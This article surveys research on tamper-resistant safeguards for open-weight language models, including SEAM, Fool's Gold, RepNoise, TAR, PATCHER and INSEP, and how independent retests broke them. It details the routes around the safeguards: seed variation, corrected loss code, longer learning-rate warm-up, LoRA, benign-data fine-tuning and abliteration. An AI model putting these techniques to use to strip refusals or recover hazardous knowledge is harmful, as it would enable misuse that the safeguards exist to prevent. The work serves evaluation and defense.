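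Other results in the paper are less clear-cut. In one experiment, the researchers built SEAM with seven categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7% and the benchmark average was 49.7%, so the model was compromised by the paper's definition. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model reached 27.1%. In another test, the researchers mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, SEAM's harmfulness was 9.5%, just below the threshold, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. SEAM clearly resisted this attack, but it did not self-destruct, since its general ability was intact.

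SEAM's protection against strong attacks assumes that the attacker follows the harmful gradient and does nothing to offset the damage. The obvious test is an attack that tries to preserve the model's general ability. Wang and colleagues tried one that also trained on harmless tasks and reported that SEAM held up. The no-win claim depends on SEAM withstanding attacks designed to learn a specific harmful task while preserving general ability, but the paper left those attacks, and tests on very large models, to future work.

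### Defensive deception: Fool's Gold

A safeguard can also leave the attacker with a working model that gives false answers. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) calls this defensive deception, after the fake files and passwords that security teams plant for intruders. The survey does not cover this method, but the method's objective resembles the look-ahead template, except that it penalizes correct harmful answers instead of harmful answers in general.

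The training simulates abliteration, a quick edit to the weights that removes refusals without further training. With the simulated edit, the model learns to answer hazardous questions fluently but with a critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of steps. Without the edit, it learns to refuse as before and to answer harmless questions normally. To test whether a behavior can depend on the attack, Russinovich trained a model to produce a harmless marker phrase only under the simulated edit. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and in 99.98% afterwards.

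Russinovich applied the full method to eight models, and seven met the preset criteria. After an attack on these seven, an AI judge found that 51% to 90% of answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defense. The claim covers only attackers who have no independent source of correct information, and only models whose original weights were never public, because anyone with the original weights could attack those instead.

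Attackers can also compare many answers to the same question, since the true answer may recur more often than any one false answer. By combining 64 answers to each question, Russinovich recovered a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of questions on a 14-billion-parameter model and 62.5% on a 27-billion-parameter one. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 24 questions, but the attack clearly defeats the second model's protection.

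Deception also makes the usual measures of harm unreliable. A detailed, convincing procedure with one wrong quantity can get a perfect StrongREJECT score, so a tester who relied on that score would conclude that the safeguard had failed completely. WMDP wouldn't reveal the safeguard's effect either, because the model keeps its knowledge and should still pick the right options. Attackers face the same problem. When Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward a defended model for complying, that model earned a higher reward than the undefended model, yet more than half of its answers contained a fatal flaw.

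Testers therefore have to measure whether the model complies and also whether its answers are true, which is much harder. According to the automated check, an attacker could correctly reconstruct at least half of the procedures from the undefended version of the largest model. Human reviewers put the share at 29% on one set of answers and 38% on another. A false answer also isn't necessarily safe, because a chemical procedure that fails as a weapon could still injure someone. Russinovich says safe deployment would require closer control over what the false answers contain.

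## What happened when RepNoise and TAR were tested again?

Small changes to the original tests broke both defenses. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They chose these two because both papers stated clear threat models and defined what would count as a failure. One member of the team, Peter Henderson, had worked on such defenses himself as lead author of the 2022 paper on self-destructing models.

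Qi and colleagues attacked the models the developers had released and mostly kept to the original threat models. They fine-tuned RepNoise's defended version of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the learning rates in the original paper. For TAR, they fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which TAR's developers had tried to remove weapons-related biology knowledge. TAR's developers had at first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and Qi and colleagues used 1,000. They ran each attack five times and checked with both teams that they had reproduced the methods correctly. They left out the version of TAR that protects refusals because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

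### Five runs instead of one

Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the training examples into an order determined by a number called the random seed. The order can matter because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The code for testing RepNoise had shuffling switched off and no other source of randomness, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figures with shuffling off, but the results varied widely when they turned it on. At the two higher of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as an undefended model.

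The same thing happened with TAR. The original paper had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run exceeded 60% for all three. The undefended model scores about 70%, and guessing scores 25%. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so the original team had reported its results accurately but had not seen how much they could vary.

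Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, later confirmed that results at 1,000 steps depend on the shuffling order, and they found why their own tests had missed this. A widely used software library had replaced the seeds they chose with a default one, so they had tested the model only on shuffling orders it had already been trained to withstand during defense training.

An invented example shows how little a single run can establish. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail and may conclude that the defense works. The chance of at least one success in five runs is

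$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

Five runs can still miss an attack that rarely succeeds. If the attack works 5% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in five runs is only 23%. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several random seeds, because a defender can't control which seeds an attacker uses.

### Better attack code

The attack on RepNoise also became stronger when Qi and colleagues replaced the program that carried it out. The original program miscalculated the loss, which measures the model's error. Training software adds filler to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length, and the loss should exclude this filler. The original program included it, along with the harmful questions, so part of each training step went toward learning things that were of no use to an attacker. When Qi and colleagues used a standard program from the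 company Hugging Face and calculated the loss only on the answers, the attack consistently made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. The bug in the evaluation of the image defense Sabre had likewise weakened the attack and made the defense look stronger than it was.

About 75% of the RepNoise test items also appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used to train the defense and to attack it. It isn't clear whether this overlap helped the defense or the attack. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without any overlap, using up to 4,986 harmful examples for the attack and 699 other questions for the test. RepNoise still made no significant difference.

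Tamirisa and colleagues had also found little benefit from RepNoise when they compared it with TAR. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training. This comparison is rough because the RepNoise model was based on Llama 2 and the other on Llama 3.

With TAR, the standard program made attacks more reliable, and changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size over the course of training, helped further. Schedules often begin with very small steps that gradually grow, a phase called warm-up, and shrink the steps again toward the end. One of the original attacks on TAR had a short warm-up and succeeded only some of the time. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and added a gradual reduction afterwards, both routine choices, and the attack then succeeded consistently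 with no more computation.

### Why the original attacks on TAR failed

To find out what had stopped the original attacks, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size during fine-tuning. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss shot up. They suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model, and that this damage caused its poor score on WMDP.

A model with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose its loss is $50w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$ and has gradient $100w$. An attacker who starts at $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.03 moves the weight to -2, then to 4, then to -8, getting further from the minimum each time. With a learning rate of 0.005, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The steps go in the right direction in both cases, but in the first case they are too long.

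With the longer warm-up, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to about zero. This fits the diagnosis well but doesn't prove it, because Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the later reduction together. They say only that TAR "may rely on" this instability.

TAR's training makes the diagnosis more plausible. According to the list Tamirisa and colleagues published, all six attacks they simulated when training the biology model started at full step size, with no warm-up. A model that breaks down when the first steps are large would resist all six, so nothing in the training required a more robust defense.

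Tamirisa and colleagues interpret the failed attacks differently. During one 1,000-step attack, they measured how evenly the model spread its predictions over all possible next pieces of text. For about the first 200 steps, the predictions were almost as even as possible. TAR's training rewards even predictions after an attack, so they concluded that the method was working as intended. Both accounts could be right, because the training doesn't specify how the model should produce even predictions, and a destructive first update may be the easiest way.

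### Is this gradient masking?

TAR's weakness closely resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues identified exploding gradients as one form of this masking. Attackers who understood why the standard attack failed needed only a minor adjustment to break each defense. They rescaled the logits to break defensive distillation and the first training steps to break TAR.

The comparison has limits. Distillation often reduced the gradient to exactly zero, whereas TAR's gradients apparently still led toward the blocked knowledge. A failed attack on TAR also ruins the attacker's copy of the model, though the attacker can easily download another. The usual check for masking is an attack that doesn't use gradients, which is hardly practical when the attacker has to search over eight billion weights.

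A more important difference is that obstructing the attacker's training can be a legitimate way to make a model tamper-resistant. An image classifier with masked gradients still has adversarial examples, which fool it however the attacker finds them. But knowledge that a language model can't express is useless to an attacker until tampering brings it out. If every method within the attacker's means failed to do that, the safeguard would work even though the knowledge was still there. TAR fell short of this because a routine training schedule got around the obstruction without requiring extra resources.

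### A change of prompt format

The first version of TAR's biology model, TAR-Bio-v1, could express some of the blocked knowledge without any tampering. The standard WMDP test gives the model a plain question and takes the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer. TAR-Bio-v1 scored about 25% on this test. But chat models are trained with special markers around a user's message, and the plain format omits them. When Qi and colleagues added the markers, the model mostly replied in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers work out which option it had chosen. Scored this way, its accuracy was above 45%. Even with the letter-based scoring, adding only the start-of-text marker raised accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%.

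TAR's developers had meanwhile found a fault in their training data. The texts they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology material they were trying to remove from the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced the problem on October 14, 2024, in *tamper-resistance*, the project's public code repository. They released a retrained model, TAR-Bio-v2, and asked people to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues had already finished testing v1 but also tested v2, and most of their results, including the five-run experiment, come from v2. The new version no longer had the prompt problem and scored between 24% and 28% in all four formats they tried.

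### Training on unrelated data

Rosati and colleagues described RepNoise as removing harmful information, and Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR's biology safeguard as a form of unlearning. Qi and colleagues tested these descriptions by fine-tuning the models on data that should not contain the supposedly removed information. Such training shouldn't restore an ability the model has really lost, so if the ability returns, it must have been in the weights all along.

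Qi and colleagues restored most of a RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions by training it on 100 harmless examples. They tried two sets of examples. One taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other contained ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. Neither set included a harmful question, and training on either took less than half the computation of the largest attack in the RepNoise paper. The result counts strongly against Rosati and colleagues' explanation of how RepNoise works, since 100 harmless examples can't have taught the model the answers to so many harmful questions. It doesn't refute their claim that RepNoise resists attacks, because they had limited that claim to attackers whose data resembled the defense's own.

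For TAR, Qi and colleagues used biology texts that Tamirisa and colleagues had wanted the model to remember. Fine-tuning v2 on these texts alone restored much of its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. This test is less conclusive because Tamirisa and colleagues had used a language model to sort the texts by whether they concerned cellular biology, and some facts that help answer the questions could have ended up in the texts used for fine-tuning. But in some runs, training on biology texts also restored accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology texts are unlikely to teach a model much about computer security, so at least part of the recovered ability was probably there before the attack.

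Tamirisa and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. When they fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This suggests that a business could customize the model without restoring much of the biology knowledge, but one such experiment is only weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. The learning rate was a tenth of the one used in their standard attacks, and a stronger run, or one on different texts, might have restored more.

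### The loss of general ability

TAR's developers had measured general ability mainly with MMLU, on which the defended model lost about 10 points. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests before any attack and found far more damage. The researchers tried two prompt formats for each test and reported the better score, because the TAR models were sensitive to the format.

| Test | Undefended | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
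|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

MMLU missed most of this because it only requires the model to pick a letter. On tasks that required a worked solution, the TAR models often produced strings of unrelated words and symbols. Even the scores in the table depend on finding a prompt format that suits the model. v2 scored zero on programming when the prompt included a start-of-text marker.

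The second version (v2) also had trouble with harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the fluency of its answers by perplexity, which is roughly how poorly another language model predicts the text. Perplexity averaged 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2. Cleaning the training data had made the block on dangerous biology more thorough, but apparently also extended it further into ordinary biology.

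TAR weakened the model's refusals too. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, the undefended model complied with 22.2%, v1 with 58.3% and v2 with 32.2%. The extra training may have undone some of the model's earlier safety training, as ordinary fine-tuning often does. A developer who used TAR to keep dangerous biology knowledge out of a model could therefore have released one that complied with more harmful requests of other kinds.

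Some of this loss of capability might be avoidable. When Tamirisa and colleagues cut the weight on tamper resistance in training to a quarter, the model's accuracy on the non-biology parts of MMLU rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, while its average WMDP accuracy after attacks rose only from 35.2% to 39.9%. But the released versions couldn't do school mathematics, and their MMLU scores hadn't shown this, so the higher score is weak evidence that the milder version could.

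Qi and colleagues judged their successful attacks on TAR by WMDP accuracy, the measure that TAR's developers had chosen, and did not run the wider set of tests on the attacked models. The results show that the blocked knowledge came back by that measure, but not whether the attacked model could also write a coherent explanation of it, which is what most attackers would need.

### An average over 28 attacks

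The original TAR paper reported the average result of 28 attacks, which it called adversaries, but most were similar. Twenty fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings, and the other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA largely broke the safeguard, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that 26 attacks leave WMDP accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is

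$$\frac{26 \times 25\% + 2 \times 60\%}{28} = 27.5\%$$

An attacker could reach 60% by choosing one of the two attacks that worked, but a reader who sees the 27.5% average would think that the safeguard had held almost perfectly. The average also depends on how many versions of each attack the testers include. Adding 20 more versions that fail would lower it to about 26.5% without making the model any safer.

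The final version of the TAR paper still has this problem. Tamirisa and colleagues used 26 attacks for biology, again including two with LoRA, and reported an average accuracy of 35.2%. That figure could mean that every attack recovered a little knowledge, but it's also very close to the 35.5% that would result if 20 attacks failed completely and six recovered everything. The paper charts each attack's result, so readers can see which ones did best. But each result is an average over three seeds, which can also hide a single successful run.

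### What the developers had disclosed and what they changed

Neither team had claimed that its defense was unbreakable. Rosati and colleagues had warned about higher learning rates, and Tamirisa and colleagues about LoRA. These warnings don't excuse the results with different seeds, because those attacks used learning rates and training methods that the original papers said the defenses could withstand. The LoRA warning also fitted poorly with Tamirisa and colleagues' broader claims. They should have either excluded LoRA from the threat model or counted its success as a failure of the defense.

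After the retest, Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their main claim from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds. They reported that in nearly all of their attacks, TAR's resistance was consistent for 500 steps regardless of how the data was shuffled, and became unpredictable only after that. This narrower claim is compatible with the wide variation that Qi and colleagues had found at 1,000 steps. But the final paper's list of attacks still leaves out the one that had worked most reliably, which used a learning-rate schedule with a long warm-up and gradual reduction. The paper therefore doesn't show that TAR would withstand that attack even for 500 steps.

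Qi and colleagues credited both teams with early progress on a hard problem and said that later versions might do better. They also found that TAR made some attacks less reliable, and accepted that defenses of this kind might still make attacks harder in some cases. At ICLR 2025, where the TAR paper also appeared, they cautioned "against over-reliance on such methods in their current state". The added difficulty may not last. With TAR, much of it came from having to find a training schedule that worked, and once someone has published one, other attackers don't have to search for it.

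## Have later safeguards held up under broader tests?

Most later safeguards have not held up under broader tests, although a few help against weak attacks. The 2024 retests covered only RepNoise and TAR, so it was unclear whether other defenses would do better. In 2026, researchers tested a wider range of defenses, some by training for longer, some by tuning many different attacks to each model, and some by using attacks that involve no training.

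### Longer training

Zloczower and colleagues used a simple, prolonged attack to test six defenses on each of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning prepare the model for small changes, and Booster and CTRAP prepare it for one simulated step of harmful training. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that an attacker who trains this away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

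The attack was LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful requests and answers. The researchers ran it at three learning rates, each time making three passes through the data (3,375 steps). At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness by the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 other harmful requests and ability by accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

In all 72 runs on defended models, harmfulness rose between release and the end of the run. The increase averaged 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022. A defense could let harmfulness rise and still help a great deal, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the undefended model reached 0.528 and the six defended ones ended between 0.515 and 0.527, so the defenses made almost no difference.

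Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defenses delay an attack rather than prevent it. The delay was often short. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model.

The clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model had lost a lot of ability before the attack, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and at the highest learning rate it ended at 0.378. VAA did worse on Qwen3, where harmfulness at the highest learning rate peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to guessing. An attacker would have little use for that final model, but could stop training earlier and keep a better version.

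CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, but Zephyr protected with CTRAP did not collapse at the highest learning rate. Its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. With Vaccine on Llama-2, ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537 during the attack, so the attacker's model was both more harmful and more capable than the one the defender had released.

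Each run used a single random seed. The failures are still informative, since one successful attack shows that a safeguard can be broken. But VAA's result on Zephyr is less certain, because TAR had also looked strong until Qi and colleagues tried other seeds. All the attacks used the same data. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove biology knowledge, so the researchers had to adapt it to protect refusals. They did not test RepNoise, TAR or SEAM.

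### More attacks, each tuned to the model

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine attacks. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal activations while it ran. A search program tuned each attack to each model. After the most damaging attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses.

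The 10% limit on lost ability affected what counted as a success. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after one type of fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.81 for plain LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data. This suggests that a tester who carefully tuned one ordinary attack would have found most of the weakness. In a smaller set of tests, the larger model was no more resistant. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the undefended Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

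Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. On two of the models, four of the defenses, including Booster and SDD, changed the average score across harmful attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, about the level of guessing, and the average harm score after attacks was still at least 0.70. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defense, but in the current version they conclude that the defenses largely fail.

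The developers of these defenses could object that settings chosen for one model may not suit another, and that some of the defenses were never meant to stop such strong attacks. To address both objections, Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, then searched again for the best attack on the tuned models.

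Under the weak attack, tuning cut Booster's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82.

The Qwen3 result is good evidence only that Booster resists attacks within a stated budget, because it withstood a fresh search for such attacks. That resistance could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data and can limit the number of steps and screen out most harmful examples. It is of little use to a developer who releases the weights, because nobody can limit a downloader to 64 steps.

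### Attacks without training

An attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested abliteration, the quick weight edit that Russinovich simulated when training the Fool's Gold models. They applied SEAM and TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often the model gave harmful answers to requests from BeaverTails, a public set of harmful prompts. Abliteration raised the rate from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with no defense.

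These figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted successes. They made 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 resulting models gave a harmful answer. The table shows the results with fewer versions.

| Versions of the edit | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 5% |
| One, chosen at random | 4% | 5% |
| One, chosen for its results on other requests | 58% | 6% |
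| Ten, chosen the same way | 70% | 15% |
| Best of 96 for each request | 73% | 26% |

For SEAM, a single well-chosen edit caused most of the increase in the rate. For TAR, the best single edit barely raised the rate above its level without an attack, so nearly all of the increase came from trying many versions on each request.

An attacker can do the same, but then has to recognize which of the 96 answers is any good. Counting this way also adds up the mistakes of the automatic judge. If each model had an independent 1% chance of giving an answer that the judge wrongly marked as harmful, the chance of at least one such mistake in 96 answers would be

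$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 0.62$$

The real effect is probably much smaller because similar models tend to give similar answers. Still, the 5% for TAR without an attack came from one model and the 26% came from 96, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

SEAM did even worse on two other sets of requests, where the rate exceeded 90%. The TAR figures on those sets are unreliable. On HarmBench, one of the two, Kuo and colleagues report different figures for the same search over 96 edits: 33% in their main results and 77% in their analysis of smaller budgets.

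These results don't refute SEAM's claimed resistance to harmful fine-tuning, but they show that the claim covers too little to protect an open-weight model. Although SEAM makes harmful training degrade the model, it relies on ordinary refusals to block harmful uses of what the model has already learned. An attacker who can remove those refusals directly can bypass the rest of the defense.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, reports the same pattern for three other models: a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, a model that had received safety training from the start, and Qwen3.5-9B. Training-free attacks substantially increased the rate of harmful responses in all three.

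*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether ordinary safety training is also getting harder to remove as developers improve it, and found that the result depended on the pair of models, the method and the attacker's budget. It compared five newer open-weight models with their predecessors on 972 harmful requests. After one family of training-free edits, the change in refusal rate from the older model to the newer one ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 37. After another family, it ranged from a drop of 26 points to a rise of 34.

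In one pair, the newer model seemed more resistant to the first family only because the test included a large set of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, it was less resistant. Young ran most of the edits only once and relied on an automatic judge, so the individual figures are uncertain. The results give developers no reason to assume that a newer model's refusals are harder to remove.

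Some newer defenses target this class of attack. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models so that harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the internal feature that abliteration removes. In their own tests on eight models, INSEP had the best average score of seven defenses. They ran both the defense training and the attacks with three seeds each, and checked that the models were refusing properly rather than producing nonsense. They say they did not test harmful fine-tuning.

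That omission matters because protection against one class of attack may not carry over to another. Kuo and colleagues trained a model against abliteration and reduced that attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but the success rate of harmful fine-tuning stayed at about 77%.

### Measuring the whole run

A test that looks only at the end of an attack can't distinguish a safeguard that failed at once from one that held for most of the run. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measured safety and ability every 100 steps during 500-step fine-tuning attacks and combined them into a single score, the tamper resistance integral:

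$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

$T$ is the length of the attack. $S(t)$ is the model's error rate on the biology questions in WMDP after $t$ steps, and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. (The published formula omits the division by $T$, but the published scores are all below 1, so the researchers must have divided by it.)

Suppose two models keep an ability of 0.6 throughout an attack. Each model's error rate on the dangerous questions starts at 0.75, the same as guessing, and drops to 0.3 when its safeguard fails. If the first fails after 400 steps and the second after 50, they end up equally dangerous but score 0.40 and 0.21. Multiplying safety by ability also means that a model can't get a high score just by being useless.

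The score is useful to a developer who wants to know how much training an attack would take. It is less useful for deciding whether a safeguard withstands a stated number of steps, because an attacker who can run 500 steps breaks both models. It also penalizes models that self-destruct under attack. If harmful training ruins a model after 100 steps, $C(t)$ falls and so does the score, even though the attacker is left with nothing useful. Dahlgren and Muhamed count keeping general ability during an attack as part of tamper resistance, which makes sense for a user who accidentally fine-tunes a model on risky data, but not for a deliberate attacker.

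Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defense, scored best of the eleven models tested, at 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand changes to its internal activations scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The difference between the two Llama models is too small to mean much, because each test used only 100 questions and the models started from different versions of Llama.

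TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average error rate on the dangerous questions was 0.917, while guessing gives 0.75. The model was therefore probably failing to give a valid answer much of the time, which would make it look safer than it was. Its low average ability, 0.144, also suggests this.

### Developers' results and outsiders' results

Casper and colleagues found a gap between developers' claims and outsiders' results. They add that ordinary unlearning and safety training often fail within dozens of steps. Defenses that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

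Casper and colleagues give the developers' claims in examples and the outsiders' findings in steps, but Hossain and colleagues summarize both in steps, as thousands or tens of thousands against several hundred. A single step usually processes several examples. In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, each step used eight, so a pass through 9,000 examples took 1,125 steps. At that rate, resistance to 4,000 examples would equal 500 steps, which is about what the outsiders found.

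The gap is therefore probably smaller than it looks, but the difference in units doesn't explain all of it. At eight examples per step, tens of thousands of examples would still be well over a thousand steps. TAR's developers also made their original claim in steps, and they later reduced it from 5,000 to hundreds.

Even having to fine-tune for thousands of steps might not deter many attackers. According to Casper and colleagues, this may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think getting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much it would slow an attacker down.

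Developers have also started to test their own defenses more thoroughly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which simulates attacks of several hundred steps during training and reuses each one many times to save computation. Its developers attacked it for 2,000 steps with five seeds, far more than the single runs in the original RepNoise tests.

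When the attacker's harmful data came from the same source as PATCHER's training data, the attack succeeded on 18.2% of requests from a public test set, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. With harmful data from another source, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the benefit in the first test depended on the attacker using data like the defender's. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they are much stronger evidence of protection against small attacks with familiar data than against attackers in general.

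### Why the results for TAR disagree

Researchers who tested TAR in 2026 reached quite different conclusions about whether it helps. The table compares four results, and lower numbers are better in each row. The first two are StrongREJECT scores, and the last two are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

| Test | Model | With TAR | Without TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, worst attack | TAR developers' own release | 0.76 | 0.88 |
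| Hossain and colleagues, average harmful attack | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, retrained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Kuo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, retrained | 50.4% | 76.6% |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, retrained | 91.2% | 56.0% |

Part of the explanation is that these are different models. The version that TAR's developers released reduced the worst-case harm score, but it had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues retrained TAR on three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

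Kuo and colleagues got the most favorable result. Of the five existing defenses they compared, TAR had the lowest attack success rate under harmful fine-tuning. It also seemed to resist abliteration well in their main experiment, but abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests in a second experiment with a different judge and setup. Their TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, about 20 points below the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may have come from giving worse answers.

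In the PATCHER tests, TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training. The way the researchers trained TAR probably explains this at least as much as the method itself does. TAR takes a lot of compute to train and is sensitive to its settings, and its own developers had found only a small benefit when they used it to protect refusals. TAR was also a rival to the PATCHER team's own defense, so the team had less reason to search for settings that would make it work.

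The studies agree on more than the table suggests. None found a version of TAR that kept harmfulness low against strong attacks while leaving the model's general ability intact. They disagree mainly on whether TAR offers a modest benefit or none, and comparing versions that different teams trained on different models can't settle that. A fairer test would compare models that TAR's developers had tuned themselves with an undefended model of equal ability.

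The broader agreement between the 2026 studies also rests on a fairly narrow set of experiments. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, several studies used harmful examples from BeaverTails, and most tested whether a model would refuse rather than whether it had the dangerous knowledge. The results are strong evidence against relying on current refusal safeguards in open-weight models, but much weaker evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material, because removing a refusal can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

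## Is dangerous knowledge removed, hidden or never learned?

Unlearning mostly hides dangerous knowledge, whereas filtering the training data keeps a model from learning much of it. An attacker can often recover hidden knowledge with a little fine-tuning on harmless text, or with no training at all, but has to teach the model anything it never learned.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning removes this fact only if the final weights give no clue whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

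$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ are the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards, and $Y$ the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so researchers look for hidden knowledge by trying to recover it.

### Evidence that unlearning hides knowledge

Deeb and Roger had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Learning some of them again should therefore not help with the rest, unless the rest are still in the weights. They measured the result as

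$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods, including RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. A model that had lost the facts could still guess some answers correctly. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%, far below 88%. Retraining still brought back many of the forgotten facts when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

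The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. For these birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts because researchers can be sure the model didn't already know them. This result suggests such tests make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

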